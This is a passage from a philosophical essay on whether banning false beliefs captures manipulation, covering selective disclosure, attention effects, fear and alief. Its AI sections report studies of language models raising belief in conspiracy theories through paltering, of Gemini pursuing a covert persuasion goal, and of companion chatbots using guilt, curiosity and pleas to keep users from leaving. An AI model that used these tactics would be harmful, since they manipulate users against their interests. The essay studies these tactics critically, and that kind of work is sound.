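The judge gets as many verdicts right with the prosecutor's test as without it. If she acquits everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts are right. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so 70 are still right. Her credences become more accurate, as her average Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.15, so a rule against making people's credences less accurate would permit the test. The people with a complaint are the 30 innocent defendants she convicts because of the test.

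All of this assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide a test result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is often realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. Even if the prosecutor can withhold results, the outcome is the same as long as the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he tells her.

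Mara's adviser could use the same method. Suppose that 10,000 clients have houses like hers and that 100 of them have pipes that will burst. The adviser offers a survey that flags all 100, along with 4,900 houses whose pipes won't burst. A flag raises a client's credence that their pipes will burst from 1% to 100/5,000, or 2%, which is just enough to make renewing worthwhile. Half the clients now renew, where none would have before. If they understand the survey, it costs them nothing on average, because those with a flag pay 400 to avoid an expected loss of 400 and the rest learn that their pipes won't burst.

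### Listeners who do not know about the selection

Suppose instead that the adviser has the claims records of 1,000 houses like Mara's, ten of which had a loss last year. The adviser picks 100 of them, deliberately including five of the ten with losses, and describes every house accurately. How far this moves Mara depends on how much evidence she already had. If her 1% credence is based on one loss among 100 houses, and she assumes the adviser's 100 are an ordinary sample, she now counts six losses in 200 houses, so her credence rises to 3% and she renews.

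A defender of the false-belief ban will say that Mara falsely believes the adviser picked the houses in the sample without regard to their claims. If she does believe this, and the adviser meant her to, then the adviser has deceived her on the traditional definition without making a false statement. The case is harder if Mara never thought about how the adviser chose the houses. A dispositionalist might still credit her with the belief, because she would be surprised to learn the truth. A representationalist who found nothing about the sample stored in her mind would say only that she lacks a true belief, which is not enough for deception on that definition.

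Suppose Mara is only 80% confident that the hundred houses are a fair sample, and would ignore them if they were not. Her credence in a loss is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%. If belief requires 90% confidence, she does not believe the sample is fair, but she still renews. She would do so at any confidence above 50%. So the ban covers some selective disclosure, but a careful adviser could avoid it by choosing examples that she trusts enough to act on, though not enough to believe they are a fair sample.

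Sceptical listeners can protect themselves to some extent. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes economic models, dating from papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers may withhold information but may not lie. If Mara knows that the adviser has 1,000 records, she can ask why she is seeing only 100 and assume that the others are less alarming. She can't do this if she doesn't know the other records exist. Sobel points out that partial disclosure can be the only equilibrium when listeners are unsure whether the speaker has the information.

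Some writers use a test for deception that doesn't require finding a false belief. The forum post *A Criterion for Deception* counts a literally true claim as deceptive if the speaker knows that the words create an inaccurate picture. Its example is the claim that a politician is letting violent criminals run free in the streets, which suggests someone opening the cells. The adviser's statement about the hundred houses would also count as deceptive under this test, whatever Mara believed about the sample.

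Sobel instead compares the message with others that the speaker could have sent. Roughly, a message is deceptive if another available message would have left the listener closer to the truth. Suppose Mara had started at 5%, and the adviser showed her records that brought her down to 3%, when the full file would have brought her to 1%. She is better informed than before, but on this definition the adviser has deceived her. Using the listener's original credence as the baseline would clear the adviser, but Sobel rejects this option, partly because a listener who ignored everything the speaker said could then still count as deceived.

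This standard is demanding. Anyone who shares less than everything they know has probably left the listener further from the truth than necessary, and Sobel allows that a doctor who spares a dying patient the details may be deceiving them harmlessly. The standard works better as a description of what partial disclosure does than as a rule for advisers.

### Honest teaching also shifts credences

A ban on deliberate attempts to change people's credences would rule out ordinary teaching. A biology teacher who shows her class the clearest fossils, and not the thousands of ambiguous fragments in the museum, is trying to change her pupils' credences. She may raise a doubtful pupil's confidence in evolution from 40% to 60% without producing a belief. Nobody thinks that she has wronged the pupil. The adviser's conduct must therefore be wrong for some reason other than shifting a credence or selecting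 the evidence, because every teacher does both.

The two cases differ in what would happen if the listener found out more. The pupil could see the whole collection, or learn how the teacher chose from it, and still have good reason to be at least as confident, whereas Mara would go back to about 1%. The teacher can also expect to raise the pupil's credence because she has seen evidence that the pupil has not. The adviser has seen evidence that Mara has not, but it supports 1%, so the adviser's expectation that Mara will end up at 3% makes sense only if she misreads what she hears. Krauss would call the result epistemic damage, though the adviser has asserted nothing false.

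### A standard for what AI systems say

Early proposals for AI systems focused on the statements themselves. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. At the time, the language model GPT-3 would repeat the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

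Evans and colleagues deliberately based their truthfulness standard on what a system says rather than on the effects of its statements. To enforce a rule against damaging falsehoods, a regulator would have to trace the consequences of each statement, and would miss victims who never realised that a system had deceived them. A rule that systems must say only what they believe would require knowing what an AI system believes, and might reward systems for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Evans and colleagues accepted that later standards might take account of harm, but thought truthfulness was the best place to start.

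That was a reasonable priority when models often got basic facts wrong. But an AI adviser that accurately described the hundred houses would meet the standard, because the standard does not cover what Mara concludes from the descriptions. Researchers have since measured how persuasive language models remain when told not to say false things.

### Conspiracy theories and accurate claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. Participants then had a short text conversation with a language model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence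 again. The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model and instruction | Participants | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard model, free to invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
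| Standard model, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

Telling the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds but had little effect on its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but did not, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Confidence in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. But even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's, which was free to invent evidence.

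The remaining 4.6-point increase is the most relevant result here. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so the model was raising confidence in falsehoods with mostly true claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The model stressed suggestive facts, left out context and put true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Average confidence rose from a little over 55 to about 60, well below a 90% belief threshold. A ban on causing false beliefs would not cover a shift of that size, although some individuals will have moved much further.

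The experiment does not cleanly test persuasion by truth alone, because 5.9% of the claims were still false. Costello and colleagues label the accuracy experiment's results exploratory because they did not register it separately in advance. They compared it with experiments on other samples, whose members averaged about 11 years older. The experiment had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, and people who already accept or reject a theory may respond differently. The instruction asked for "accurate and truthful arguments", which could have led the model to avoid misleading implications as well as false claims. Banning only false statements might have reduced the effect less.

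In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four newer models, since superseded, that were allowed to invent evidence. Grok 4 raised confidence in the theories by 20.9 points, and 82% of its claims for them were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised confidence by 23.2 points, though only 41% of its claims for the theories were false. The models differ in other ways, but this suggests that the additional false claims added little to the persuasive effect. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and lowered confidence by 14.0 points.

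### A covert goal without misinformation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested a model in a role closer to that of Mara's adviser. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, had to take a position on a public policy, divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or choose between two food supplements. A third read cards that favoured one option. The others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, and in the other half they told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt.

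Here are the shares of participants who began on the opposite side and crossed over to the favoured one.

| Subject | Slanted cards | Covert goal, no deception | Covert goal, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and public policy, the model changed nearly as many minds when told not to deceive as when told to manipulate, and the small differences were not statistically significant. In finance, it also affected what people did with money they believed was real. Of those who talked to the model when it was told not to deceive, 60% staked a bonus payment on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In health, the model did no better than the cards unless it was told to manipulate, and participants found it repetitive and unhelpful.

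In the public policy conversations, an automated judge still found manipulative techniques in 8.8% of the responses the model gave under this instruction, compared with 30.3% when it was told to use them. The model may also have said false things despite being told not to deceive, so these results show the effect of the instruction, not of perfect truthfulness. Because the cards were one-sided, the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading slanted material. It doesn't show how far either moves people from the views they would have held after seeing balanced information.

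Akbulut and colleagues call these crossings changes of belief, but someone could cross by moving from 49 to 51 on a scale of 100. In the finance task, the scale recorded how a participant would divide 1,000 pounds or dollars between the two funds, not their confidence in a proposition. Someone can move money into the riskier fund without believing anything false about either.

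## Attention and emotion

The adviser can affect what Mara thinks about when she decides without changing any of her credences. If she has a photograph of a flooded kitchen in front of her, she may think mostly about the loss. She learns nothing from the photograph, because she already knew what a burst pipe does to a kitchen.

### How looking might change a choice

Psychologists have a precise model of this kind of influence, now called the attentional drift-diffusion model. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, tracked people's eyes while they chose between snacks. They adapted the drift-diffusion model, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence about two options until it favours one by a set amount. In their version, evidence tends to build towards the option the person is looking at, because the brain discounts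 the value of the other.

The total starts at 0, and the person takes the left item if it reaches +1 or the right item if it reaches −1. Each millisecond, the total changes by *d*(*L* − *θR*) plus random noise while they look at the left item, and by *d*(*θL* − *R*) plus noise while they look at the right item. Here *L* and *R* are the values of the left and right items, *d* sets the speed, and *θ* is the fraction of its value that an item keeps while the person looks away from it. Where the person looks makes no difference if *θ* is 1, and they ignore whatever they are not looking at if *θ* is 0.

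Suppose the same process governs Mara's choice. She values being covered at 3 and keeping her 400 at 4, and *θ* is 0.3. While she attends to the cover, evidence builds towards renewing at a rate of 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.8. While she attends to the money, it builds towards keeping the money at a rate of 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.1. If she divides her time equally, evidence builds towards keeping the money at an average rate of 0.65. The two options balance when she spends a share *s* of her time on the cover such that 1.8*s* = 3.1(1 − *s*), so *s* is 3.1/4.9, or about 63%. If the photograph keeps her attention on the cover 70% of the time, evidence builds towards renewing at an average rate of 0.33, although she still values being covered less than keeping the money.

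Attention cannot make up for a very low value. If Mara valued the cover at 1, evidence would move away from renewing even while she attended only to the cover, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 is −0.2. These rates are also averages, so with the noise she might renew after dividing her attention equally, or keep her money after staring at the photograph. In the snack experiment, people chose the item they had rated higher only 78% of the time.

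The 39 participants rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. A *θ* of 0.3 fitted the group's choices best. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, the average *θ* was 0.52, which would raise the balance point in Mara's case to 73%.

People may look at a snack because they have already chosen it, so tracking their eyes doesn't prove that looking causes choosing. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested this possibility on data from six studies. If attention multiplies value, the snack someone looks at last should have a greater advantage when both snacks are highly rated. People who choose a snack they rated lower should also have spent unusually long looking at it. Neither pattern appeared. A rival model, in which people choose first and then look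 at their choice while pressing the key, explained much of the data. It couldn't explain why longer looks early in a decision are also associated with choosing an item, and Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably both affects choices and follows them.

Experiments that control what people look at provide better evidence of cause. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) pooled such experiments. By chance alone, people would pick the favoured option 50% of the time. They picked it 54.1% of the time when researchers showed it for longer, and 53.2% of the time when researchers made it the last thing they saw. Making it the first thing they saw had no detectable effect. These effects are much smaller than a *θ* of 0.3 would suggest, so Mara's example probably exaggerates what a photograph could do. But an adviser with 10,000 evenly divided clients would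 still gain about 410 renewals from a shift to 54.1%, without any single client being able to tell that they had been influenced.

### Timing a moral choice

In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (2015), Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues tried to influence answers to moral questions without controlling where participants looked. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then looked freely at two answers on a screen, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the computer removed both and prompted the participant to choose. If this had not happened after three seconds, it prompted them anyway.

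One group of 20 people chose the target 58.2% of the time, and another group of 21 chose it 55.4% of the time. None of them noticed that their eyes had controlled the timing. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, compare the participants to a diner who has given up veal for moral reasons but is wavering between veal and chicken. The waiter happens to arrive while she is looking at the veal. A waiter who watched her eyes could choose that moment on purpose and influence her order without telling her anything.

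These percentages leave out the trials in which time ran out. In 2018, Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley explained how this omission can exaggerate the effect of timing. Someone who is sure that murder is never justifiable may barely glance at "sometimes". If "sometimes" is the target, time runs out and the researchers discard the trial, but if "never" is the target, the trial counts and the person chooses "never", as they would have anyway. The discarded trials are therefore mostly ones in which the person would not have chosen the target. When Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version of the experiment, the timing influenced some perceptual judgments, but its apparent effect on moral judgments disappeared once they counted every trial.

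Pärnamets and colleagues had also reported results for all trials. The target's share fell to 53.8% in one group and 53.3% in the other, but both remained statistically significant. In *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Falandays and Spivey (2020) repeated the experiment with 56 students to find out why the two teams disagreed. They chose moral questions that had divided similar students roughly equally, so that firm opinions would interfere less.

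| Trials counted (moral questions) | Share choosing the target |
|---|---|
| Only those in which the participant's gaze triggered the question | 62.7% |
| Only those in which time ran out | 20.2% |
| All trials | 52.3% |

Most of the apparent effect therefore came from discarding trials. The remaining 2.3 points were significant in a simple test, but not in a stricter one that allowed for differences between participants and between questions (*p* = 0.087).

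*The Power of Attention* (2018) describes an experiment that needed no exclusions. The two answers to each question appeared and disappeared in the order in which an earlier participant had looked at them. On moral questions, people chose the earlier participant's answer 53% of the time. The order had no effect on answers to questions about helping others, such as carrying a stranger's shopping. For moral questions, a reasonable estimate seems to be a shift of two to four percentage points among people who are close to undecided, though the true effect may be zero.

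Even a small effect may fall under the ban. Pärnamets and colleagues asked participants to pick the answer they considered morally right, so someone prompted to choose while looking at "sometimes justifiable" may have come to believe it. If that answer is false, an agent who thought so and timed the question to produce it would have deceived the participant, however unusual the method. But a hurried answer may be little more than a guess. In the snack experiments, participants usually have nothing to be wrong about. Mara might conclude that renewing is the better deal, which is false on expected money alone, or she might sign without concluding anything.

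### Misleading emphasis

Other kinds of emphasis are plainly visible. In *The role of attention and frames on third-party punishment and compensation choices*, Civai, Capraro and Polonio (2025) used a game in which one player can take money from another. A third person then decides whether to spend their own money on punishing the offender or compensating the victim. One version shows the players' amounts as digits. Another shows the same amounts as piles of coins, and the offender's taller pile tends to catch the eye. Civai and colleagues found that people spent more on punishment when the display drew their attention to the offender's gains.

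Philosophers use "salience" for how strongly something draws a person's attention compared with other things. Sebastian Watzl describes attention as a ranking of what is in a person's mind, and argues that the ranking can be good or bad in ways that cannot be reduced to the person's beliefs. Jessie Munton argues that prejudice can consist in such a ranking. On this view, someone with only accurate beliefs about a social group could still be prejudiced if they thought of its crime rate whenever they met one of its members. Susanna Siegel has applied the idea to journalism, where editors affect what the public thinks about by choosing what goes on the front page.

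If these philosophers are right, the adviser can make Mara think worse without giving her a false belief. A defender of the ban can reply that emphasis implies something like "this is what matters". Paul Grice, whose work underlies most discussions of implied meaning, pointed out that listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant. If the adviser talks at length about the 20,000 and mentions the 1% once, Mara will naturally suppose that the size of the loss matters more than its probability. That is false, because halving the probability reduces her expected loss by as much as halving the size. If the adviser meant her to believe it, he or she has deceived her by implication, much as an unmarried person does by wearing a wedding ring.

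This reply works for many slanted headlines and sales pitches, but less well when the audience recognizes that the emphasis is misleading. Mara may know that the adviser earns a commission and reject the suggestion that the size of the loss matters most, yet keep picturing the kitchen, which is where the adviser wanted her attention.

The reply doesn't cover emphasis that a person never notices. An implication of Grice's kind depends on the listener recognising that someone means something by what they say or do. The participants in the gaze-timing experiments didn't know that the computer was favouring an answer, so they had no message to interpret. A shopper who reaches for the jar at eye level doesn't usually take its position as a recommendation. Falandays and colleagues altered a computer mouse so that the cursor moved slightly more easily towards one answer. That difference carries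 no message about which answer matters, but it had a small but significant effect on what people chose.

Unnoticed emphasis could also produce false beliefs about how common something is. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people tend to judge events more common when examples come easily to mind. The photograph might therefore lead Mara to overestimate how often pipes burst, and the ban would apply if the adviser intended her to believe a wrong figure and she did. Whether emphasis has this effect has to be checked case by case. Pärnamets and colleagues asked their group of 21 how important each moral issue was, and the ratings did not differ detectably between people who chose the target and people who chose the other answer. This suggests that the timing did not change beliefs about importance, but the evidence is weak because the question was about the issue as a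 whole and not about either answer.

A dispositionalist might say that if Mara keeps thinking about the loss and acts on it, she already partly believes that it matters most. The ban would then at least partly cover unnoticed emphasis, but it would also cover placing the jar at eye level, even though a shopkeeper has to put something there.

### Can fear be false?

The photograph may also frighten Mara. The Stoics held that emotions are judgments, and Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum have more recently defended versions of this view. On this theory, fearing a dog involves judging that it is dangerous. Philosophers call fear fitting when its object is dangerous, so unfitting fear would involve a false judgment. An agent who deliberately caused such fear, knowing that there was no danger, would be causing a false belief, which the ban as worded would cover.

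It is less clear that the ban would cover what happens to Mara. A 1% chance of losing 20,000 is a real but modest danger, and her fear is too strong for it. If the judgment involved in fear is just "this is dangerous", it was true before the adviser frightened her and stays true however frightened she becomes. To find an error, a judgment theorist has to include a degree of danger in the judgment, such as "this is dangerous enough to be worth paying 400 to avoid". That is false for someone who can absorb the loss and cares only about expected money.

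The best-known objection to judgment theories is that people can be afraid while knowing they are safe, as many are on a glass walkway. Someone who was once badly bitten may fear an old dog she knows is harmless. A judgment theory implies that she believes both that the dog is dangerous and that it isn't. People do hold contradictory beliefs, and the models of fragmented storage described earlier would allow it. But it seems odd to say she believes the dog is dangerous when the belief would guide so little of what she does: she wouldn't warn a neighbour about the dog or bet that it will bite someone.

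Perceptual theories avoid the contradiction by treating fear as similar to seeing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, the dog seems dangerous to someone who knows that it isn't. Her fear misrepresents the dog, but she has no false belief about it. William James's older theory, from 1884, treats fear as the feeling of changes in one's own body, such as a racing heart. On that theory, fear cannot misrepresent the dog because it does not represent the dog at all.

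Bennett Helm objects to perceptual theories of emotion that there seems to be something irrational about fearing a dog one knows to be harmless, whereas it is not irrational to see two equal lines as unequal in a visual illusion. If he is right, fear commits people to more than an appearance does, though perhaps to less than a belief does. A rule could avoid the dispute by listing unfitting emotions separately from false beliefs, as Robert Noggle's account of manipulation does.

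Fear can also work through attention. People find it hard to stop thinking about what frightens them, so an adviser who scares Mara may not need to leave a photograph on the desk. On the numbers used earlier, if fear kept the cover in her mind 70% of the time, she would tend to renew on any of these theories, even if her beliefs about the odds stayed the same.

### Chatbots and goodbyes

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer AI companions for friendship, romance or support, and their makers generally earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six such apps responded when users said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the farewell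 used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a well-being app called Flourish, produced none.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

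| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Plea that it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complaint that the user is leaving without giving an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
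| Remark that it wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The researchers had told participants to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, and they had been talking for only 15 minutes. But the same was true of people who received the ordinary goodbye, and most of them left almost at once.

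The plea is the clearest candidate for deception because it claimed that the chatbot existed only for that participant, which was false. Yet it had the smallest effect of the five tactics, and there is little sign that people believed it. Anyone who believed it would probably have felt guilty about leaving, but guilt did not explain the effect of any tactic. One participant cheerfully replied that they were leaving and that the chatbot was going to stop existing.

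Participants did not have to believe that the chatbot had hold of their arm to keep sending messages, especially since the screen had a prominent button for ending the conversation. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after the chatbot's reply, as it did with the other tactics. Some participants stayed to object, and one asked whether the chatbot was threatening them. The complaint about leaving too soon suggests, perhaps falsely, that a friendship has begun, but it also puts the user in the position of someone walking out on a conversation, which is awkward whether or not they believe in the friendship.

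The most effective tactic, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, relied least on falsehood. It made people curious. De Freitas and colleagues read 50 of the conversations that continued after this remark and found curiosity in all of them. A curious person has to believe that there is something to hear, but the chatbot can make that true by saying something. The ban would apply only if the remark was meant to make the user expect something worth hearing and nothing of the kind followed. Another hook that De Freitas and colleagues describe, an offer to show the user a selfie that the chatbot took that day, does depend on a falsehood, unless the user takes it as part of a game.

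In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the remark raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change how much people expected to enjoy continuing the conversation. The remark worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

Users' complaints would not lead a regulator to this tactic either. Another 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea and 43 after the remark about one more thing. People rated that remark as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to leave the app or warn others about it. A ban on false beliefs therefore applies most clearly to the plea, which already drives users away, and hardly at all to the remark, which keeps them longest.

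Many participants who stayed were being polite. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations, 50 for each tactic. About 43% contained a polite reply, and in three-quarters the participant said again that they were leaving. One person whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" suggested talking again after eight that evening. The researchers did not ask whether participants thought the chatbot had feelings. If some wrongly thought it did, the plea exploited a false belief they may already have had, which a ban on causing new false beliefs would not cover. The others were being polite to a chatbot they believed could not be offended.

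## Aliefs: automatic reactions that conflict with belief

Some people are polite to a chatbot even though they believe it cannot be offended, so their beliefs do not support their reaction. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) gathered similar cases and argued that they involve a mental state other than belief, which she called alief. If she is right, an adviser could influence Mara's aliefs without giving her a false belief.

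### Four cases and a definition

A glass walkway that opened at the Grand Canyon in 2007 curves 70 feet out from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, and visitors can see the drop beneath their feet. One woman gripped the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and did not dare move towards the middle. Even visitors who stride to the middle may feel dizzy and afraid. Yet they must believe the glass will hold, because hardly anyone would step onto it otherwise.

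The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues produced similar conflicts in the laboratory. In one experiment, people ate a piece of good chocolate fudge. The researchers then offered them two more pieces of the same fudge, one shaped like a disc and the other like dog faeces. People were reluctant to eat the one shaped like faeces, though they knew only the shape was different. In other experiments, people hesitated to drink juice that a sterilised dead cockroach had touched, and threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked.

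In Gendler's third case, which happened to her, she left her wallet at home before a trip and had to borrow cash from a friend when she arrived. While thanking him and explaining that she had no wallet, she was rummaging in her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. In the fourth case, from the philosopher Kendall Walton, Charles is watching a horror film. When a green slime on the screen heads towards him, he shrieks and clutches his chair, though he knows the slime isn't real.

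An alief typically links a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are the sight of a sheer drop, fear and an impulse to back away. They occur together because the past experience of the person or their ancestors has associated them. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts can set off all three, whether or not the person notices. The alief prepares a movement without carrying it out, so a visitor can keep walking despite the urge to retreat.

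Stepping onto a wooden porch sets off aliefs too, but people don't notice them because they match the belief that the porch is solid. Gendler calls an alief belief-discordant when its tendencies conflict with what the person believes.

### Why more familiar explanations fail

Gendler rejects self-deception, doubt and forgetting as explanations. Self-deceived people are reluctant to admit what they really believe, but the visitors readily say that the glass is safe. Someone who is unsure of the weather and leaves an umbrella at home is taking a small risk and may feel lucky to stay dry, but Charles does not leave the cinema feeling lucky that the slime stayed on the screen. Gendler had not forgotten that her wallet was missing when she reached for it, because she was talking about that at the time.

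Many people avoid walking under ladders but will go under one if they are about to miss a train. The philosopher H. H. Price thought that they half-believe ladders bring bad luck, and drop the half-belief when it becomes inconvenient. Gendler replies that a fear of heights doesn't go away so easily. If her child were in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, she would probably manage to cross it, but she would still shudder.

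Another possible explanation remains, which is imagination. Rozin's team filled two bottles with sugar in front of participants, who then chose which bottle to label as sugar and which as sodium cyanide. They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labelled cyanide, perhaps because they were imagining poison in it. In a follow-up, that label instead read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Anyone who followed the label would imagine a bottle without poison, but participants were still reluctant to drink something sweetened with sugar from it. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" sets off the alief even when "not" comes before it.

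This matters for a ban on causing false beliefs because it suggests that a true denial can frighten people. The adviser could tell Mara, "I'm not saying you'll come home to water pouring through the ceiling." She would form no false belief, but she might well feel a little of the fear she would feel if she opened the door and saw it.

Gendler also suspected that aliefs drive much of ordinary behaviour, but her evidence for this now looks weaker. She relied on priming experiments, in which researchers expose people to words or images and look for effects on what they do next. In a famous example, people walked more slowly to the lift after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study in 2012, they found this effect only if the experimenters expected it. The walkway and fudge examples do not depend on priming experiments,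 but they show only that aliefs sometimes interfere with what people do.

### A watch set five minutes fast

Some people set their watches five minutes fast so that they won't be late. Suppose a woman's watch shows 9:45 and she has no doubt that it is really 9:40. On Gendler's account, seeing 9:45 makes her feel rushed and gets her moving, which her belief that it is 9:40 would not have done. The watch changes her behaviour without giving her a false belief about the time. This is influence below the level of belief, but she chose it and it probably does her good.

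An attempt to influence people's aliefs may work even when they know about it, whereas a lie usually stops working once people are told about it. Gendler observes that people who want to talk themselves into a belief have to hide what they are doing from themselves, but that they can knowingly cultivate an alief. The same seems to be true when one person influences another. A father who puts the kitchen clock forward and tells his children he has done so may still get them to school on time. Similarly, a shop can openly charge 9.99 for a scarf, and Gendler's customer believes that it costs nearly ten but alieves that it costs only nine.

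Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, explains the reaction to the fast watch differently, grouping it with absent-minded mistakes such as flicking the switch for a bulb one knows is broken. The person acts from an old habit until they remember what they know, and Albahari thinks that for that moment they have something between an alief and a belief. This explanation fits an owner who glances at her watch, panics and then remembers that it is fast, but it fits less well if she subtracts the five minutes at once and still feels hurried.

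### Is alief a separate kind of state?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that psychology needs aliefs. His *Against Alief* poses a dilemma about the representation in an alief, which could be either a complete thought, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", or a string of associated ideas, such as "cyanide, danger, avoid".

If an alief is a complete thought, it looks much like a belief. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and they too come with feelings and prepare people to act. Believing there is a tiger in your bed, for example, would frighten you and make you ready to run. If an alief is only a string of ideas, it can't explain why Rozin's participants avoided the bottle with the cyanide label rather than anything else around them. Something in their minds must have connected the danger to that bottle.

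Mandelbaum adds that these states seem to take part in reasoning. People will pay extra for clothing worn by a celebrity they admire, but the premium shrinks if someone has washed it since. Few buyers would say that the celebrity's essence is in the fabric, but they behave as if they had concluded that it was there and that washing would remove it. A string of ideas cannot serve as a premise, so Mandelbaum suspects that these people have ordinary beliefs that are unconscious and contradict what they say.

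Gendler can accept that the representation is sometimes a complete thought, because her definition allows it. She would then need another way to distinguish aliefs from beliefs, and Mandelbaum suggests their response to evidence. Learning that the glass is safe can change a belief at once, whereas an alief might fade only with repeated exposure. Albahari proposes that they differ in function. Beliefs, including those of animals, keep track of how things are and combine with desires to guide action. Aliefs prepare the body to react quickly, and the belief system then assesses whether the reaction is warranted.

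The difference between how aliefs and beliefs respond to evidence is less clear than it seems. *Gendler on alief* (Nagel 2011) describes a card game with four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and to avoid them, before they could report that anything was wrong. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card, and most could explain it by about the 80th. Other researchers argue that the players knew more at the start than the experimenters' questions revealed. Even so, the players' automatic reactions responded to evidence, and may have done so faster than their considered judgments.

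People's sincere statements can also be slow to respond to evidence. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne imagines a teenager who says that he can get a good job without working hard. He would change his mind if his friends told him that the job market had become tougher, but not if his family did. Marley-Payne also cites an experiment in which basketball experts predicted the result of a game. Those who had to analyse their reasons before answering did worse than those who simply answered. If a state had to respond perfectly to evidence to count as a belief, many stated opinions would not be beliefs either.

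Nagel also questions Gendler's claim that aliefs can produce action without help from desire. The walkway may trigger the desire to stay alive, which is so strong and constant that a merely apparent danger is enough to set it off. Research on the fear of spiders raises another difficulty. People with a phobia of spiders are as likely as anyone else to call the fear irrational, and in one study their automatic associations with spiders were no stronger than other people's. The difference was that they failed, or did not try, to override the reaction. Gendler could say that everyone has the same alief about spiders and that some people control it better, but she would then need to explain when control fails.

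According to a review that Nagel quotes, automatic reactions predict behaviour mainly when people have little opportunity or motivation to control themselves. An adviser who wanted Mara's alief to determine what she does might therefore do better to hurry her than to frighten her more.

### Explaining the conflict without aliefs

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. For example, people might refuse the fudge because they correctly expect it to disgust them and would rather avoid that. This kind of explanation is convincing for choices such as refusing food, but less so for trembling, which people seldom do because they want to, or for looking in a bag for a wallet they have just said is missing.

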